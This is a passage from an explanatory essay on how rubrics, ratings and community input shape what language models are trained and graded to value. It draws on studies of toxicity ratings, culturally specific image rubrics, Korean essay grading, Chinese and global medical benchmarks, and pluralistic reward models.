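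People in the same group often disagreed too. The researchers measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of graders. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. Two groups can therefore have different average ratings even when the members of each group don't share a standard.

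Next, the researchers fine-tuned seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, to prefer answers that participants had rated as less toxic. They varied how they prepared the ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the resulting models' answers from 0 to 1:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five steps | −0.242 |
| All ratings, merged into three steps | −0.225 |
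| All ratings, merged into two steps | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, which used the most common rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging did nearly as well, even though it also merges everyone's opinions into one number. Majority voting may have done worse mainly because of how it picked a rating. Answers had about three raters each and there were five possible ratings, so there was often no most common one, and the researchers broke ties at random. This would explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Training on unanimous ratings was also at a disadvantage, because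 people disagreed about some 85% of the answers, which left few examples.

Training on the five-step ratings cut toxicity about 22% more than training on binary ones. The researchers created the binary ratings by merging steps of the five-step scale and dropping the neutral ratings, so the result shows what a developer loses by discarding detail. People who had to answer yes or no might have judged differently.

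### Is lower toxicity a neutral yardstick?

All these results depend on how GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity. Its prompt gave it the role of "a fairness and safety researcher" and a single definition of toxic language. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time. This suggests that the scores match expert opinion fairly well, but not that all the groups in the study would accept them.

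The choice of grader matters most when comparing models trained on different groups' ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on women's ratings 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, it scored models trained on liberals' ratings 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Ali and colleagues call these differences improvements, but the differences could also mean that GPT-4o-mini's standards are closer to those of women, liberals and White participants. If men and women judge toxicity differently, a model that learned men's standard accurately would get a worse score for it. A fairer test would have both men and women rate the answers of both models.

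Some of the original answers were bad by almost any standard, such as one that called for a child's killer to be castrated and buried alive, and most people would probably be glad if a chatbot stopped writing them. But people disagree about whether rudeness is a fault at all in a crude joke or a blunt opinion, and a lower toxicity score doesn't resolve that disagreement.

### Criteria from the people depicted

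Johnson and colleagues held workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala, two states in southern India. Each group reviewed generated images and real photographs of two objects from its culture, and blind participants heard descriptions of them. Participants said which pictures could represent the object to the public, then listed what a good picture must show. The researchers turned these discussions into yes-or-no criteria.

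The researchers had GPT-4o write its own rubrics, and some left out or got wrong things that participants knew. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch, required a display for visual feedback, which a blind user can't see. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, omitted the black disc on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. But its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, overlapped substantially with the community's.

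Some of what participants wanted reflected their preferences rather than facts. Notetakers come with either a braille or an ordinary keyboard. Blind participants consistently preferred to see braille keyboards, which emphasise touch and fit with their campaigns for public investment in accessible technology. Even complete information about notetakers wouldn't be enough for a model to predict how these people wanted others to see them. But a rubric that required braille keyboards would fail an accurate photograph of a notetaker with an ordinary keyboard, which some blind people use.

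Participants disagreed about 33% of the images across all the workshops. They disagreed about whether a cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so Johnson and colleagues left tape out of the rubric. This still favours the participants who accepted the tape, because images showing it can now pass. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested criteria risks repeating dominant views.

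The communities' influence weakened again when GPT-4o applied the rubrics to new images, because it couldn't apply every criterion reliably. Its overall verdicts matched those of a research team member 78% to 88% of the time, depending on the object. But GPT-4o accepted 17% of the 50 images of the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, while the team member rejected all of them. The two agreed only 39% of the time on whether an image showed a valid arrangement of braille dots, a criterion that blind people had helped choose.

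### A rubric that favours polished writing

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) looked at how a rubric's points can favour one kind of writer. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature helped write a 100-point rubric, then graded 6 essays by school students and 24 by language models. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the school students' essays averaged 53.44.

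Spelling and a suitably formal style account for 44.7% of that difference. Every reader gave every model's essay full marks for spelling. The students scored higher than all four models on natural Korean phrasing and creative content, and tied with the best model on creative expression. The readers agreed least on these three criteria, with intraclass correlations (another measure of agreement) between 0.091 and 0.185, compared with 0.605 for the total score.

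Expression accounted for half of the rubric's points, compared with 10 out of 45 in the National Institute of Korean Language framework that the readers had drawn on. But different weights would probably not have put the students ahead. On average, the models outscored the students by 23.40 points across the twelve criteria where they led and trailed by 5.05 across the other four. Those four would have to count more than 4.6 times as much to close the gap.

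The rubric also made no allowance for age. A nine-year-old loses points for spelling mistakes that are normal at that age, while a model told to write like a nine-year-old gets full marks for making none. The models led by 24.75 points at elementary-school level and 8.63 at high-school level, but these figures come from two student essays at each level. The readers also guessed whether a student or a model had written each essay while grading it, which could have influenced their scores.

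### Medicine in China and everywhere else

HealthBench has a close counterpart in China. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, describe a benchmark that also uses criteria by physicians but differs in who wrote them and how they count:

| | HealthBench | ClinConsensus |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 262 physicians | 141 physicians |
| Size | 5,000 conversations | 2,500 cases |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 75,000, with 30 for each case |
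| Weights | From −10 to +10 | All equal |
| Score | Points as a share of the maximum | No credit for an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria |
| Intended setting | Global | China |

The Chinese physicians could draw on a list of 73 general criteria when they wrote rubrics for individual cases. One criterion gives priority to Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, when sources differ. Others require answers to comply with Chinese law on online medical services and not to recommend drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. If a drug is approved in the United States but not in China, an American doctor's rubric might reward an answer for recommending it while a Chinese doctor's rubric might penalise the same answer, and both doctors would be right about their own patients.

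Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice. It means that missing a dangerous drug interaction lowers a score no more than missing a minor courtesy, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't reflect how serious an error is. They based the threshold for partial credit, 10 criteria, on what busy physicians happened to write. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded these answers and found that they met 10.19 criteria on average.

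The main grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the physicians. On the same answers, it marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A small model trained on physicians' verdicts agreed with them more closely than GPT-5.1 did. The researchers still preferred GPT-5.1 for the main results because it hadn't been trained on the benchmark's labels and its strictness made the scores conservative.

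ClinConsensus is explicitly Chinese, and its creators say anyone who uses it elsewhere must validate it again. HealthBench is presented as global, which makes local habits in its criteria harder to notice. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of high-quality clinical evidence. They warn that this could turn regional biases and individual clinicians' quirks into standards.

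The finding that few HealthBench physicians were consistently strict or lenient doesn't resolve this objection. Doctors who trained in the same region may agree with each other because they share a habit. Asking doctors from several regions to write rubrics for the same conversations would be a better test. Stronger evidence would correct some habits, but a rubric also needs values that evidence can't supply. For example, a trial can show how many strokes a drug prevents and how many bleeds it causes, but not how much risk of bleeding a patient should accept.

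### The case for writing criteria down

These criticisms were possible because the criteria were written down. Anyone who reads the ClinConsensus list can see that it gives priority to Chinese guidelines, and a hospital in Kenya could replace that line with one that gives priority to its own. Park and Han could trace nearly half of the models' lead to two criteria because the readers had graded each criterion separately. If the readers had only picked the better essay in each pair, the models would probably still have won most of the time, but the results wouldn't have shown whether spelling or argument was the reason.

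Comparisons reflect values too. If a developer trained a reward model on choices by US contractors like those who graded HelpSteer, the model would learn their tastes without anyone listing them. A person who suspected a bias would have to infer it from thousands of choices, and the developer would probably have to collect new choices to correct it. With a rubric, someone who objects to a criterion can quote it and propose a different wording. The developer can then grade the same answers with both versions and see which verdicts change.

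*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes a similar argument about combining people's preferences. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons combines their preferences implicitly. If developers use an explicit procedure instead, other people can audit it, debate it and ask for changes.

### What written criteria can hide

People can dispute a rubric only if they can see it, and developers of commercial models have published little about theirs. Zheng and colleagues have released 900 of their cases, with 27,000 criteria, and share the rest with researchers on request. Even a public rubric can be too long to check in full. Reading all 75,000 criteria at a minute each would take 1,250 hours, though a critic could search them for a particular drug or guideline.

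Shan and Shao argue in their ethics statement that vague criteria and the formula for combining scores can also conceal whose values dominate. The resulting score can look more authoritative than it is. Johnson and colleagues' method labels each image of a cane as culturally appropriate or not. Someone who saw only the label wouldn't know that it was based on workshops with ten people, who disagreed about the tape. The researchers say their findings may not hold for the wider community, but people who reuse a score can easily miss such warnings.

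Critics have long objected that school rubrics leave out too much. Bob Broad, a scholar of writing assessment, argued in *What We Really Value* (2003) that a short, standardised rubric omits much of what teachers respond to in students' work. He wanted teachers to discuss actual essays and record the values that emerged. In Johnson and colleagues' workshops, participants similarly reacted to pictures before listing any criteria.

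Graders also tend to disagree about qualities that are hard to define, so a developer trying to make a rubric more reliable may remove those qualities. In the Korean study, agreement on which students did best was weakest for the two creativity criteria and natural phrasing. Dropping these three criteria would increase the models' lead from 18.35 points to 23.34. Comparisons have an advantage here because a reader can prefer a lively essay without saying what makes it lively.

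### Giving more people a say

One remedy is to let the public draft the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on a constitution its staff had written. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. This is good evidence that public drafting needn't make a model less capable. However, the organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, such as whether to put the common good ahead of individual liberty. As a result, the constitution, like the rubric for the cane, offers little guidance on the disagreements that people most needed help settling.

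Developers could instead write separate rubrics for different groups. Ali and colleagues tested a related idea by training each model on one group's ratings, and the models' scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. People within each group disagree so much that a rubric for women or for conservatives would still misrepresent many of them. Separate rubrics may work better for groups that share a practice, such as physicians in China, who work under the same drug regulator, or mridangam players, who know what the instrument's drumhead needs. Shan and Shao propose a similar division for languages, in which all rubrics share criteria such as factual accuracy but each language has its own criteria for formality.

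Workshops for thousands of communities would be expensive. Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers could first show community members a rubric written by a model, and hold workshops only if it seems badly wrong. Of the objects in their study, community members would probably have caught the notetaker's visual display and raised few objections about the saree. The researchers haven't tested whether people who start from a model's draft would still mention preferences like the one for braille keyboards.

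Freedman's method represents individuals instead of groups. It learns a small set of reward functions V₁ to V_K from many people's comparisons, then gives person n a personal reward model:

Rₙ(x, y) = Σₖ wₙₖ · Vₖ(x, y)

Only the weights wₙₖ differ between people, and ten comparisons can be enough to estimate them, according to earlier work that Freedman cites. A jury of these personal models ranks several answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, in which near-identical answers can't split the vote. As values change, a developer can add new jurors without relearning the reward functions.

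So far, Freedman has tested this only on simulated people from three centuries, setting how much each cohort cares about values such as equality and authority. Most of those from the sixteenth century count equality against an answer, while most from the twenty-first count it strongly in favour. The winning answer could depend heavily on the jury's members and voting rule. The experiment shows that the method works as designed, but not that real people would accept a jury's choice as fair. The method is also less transparent than a rubric. An auditor can see how each juror voted, but the reward functions have no names, so the auditor can't tell from the weights what the juror cared about.

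Users can also choose criteria themselves, such as SteerLM's attributes or the written principles in RLBFF, although a judge may not apply a principle as the user intended. Letting users choose suits matters that affect only them, such as the length of an answer, but it does less for other people whom the answer concerns. For example, a sighted person who asks for a picture of a guide cane may be satisfied with a walking stick. Blind people's wishes will affect that picture only if the developer considered them beforehand.
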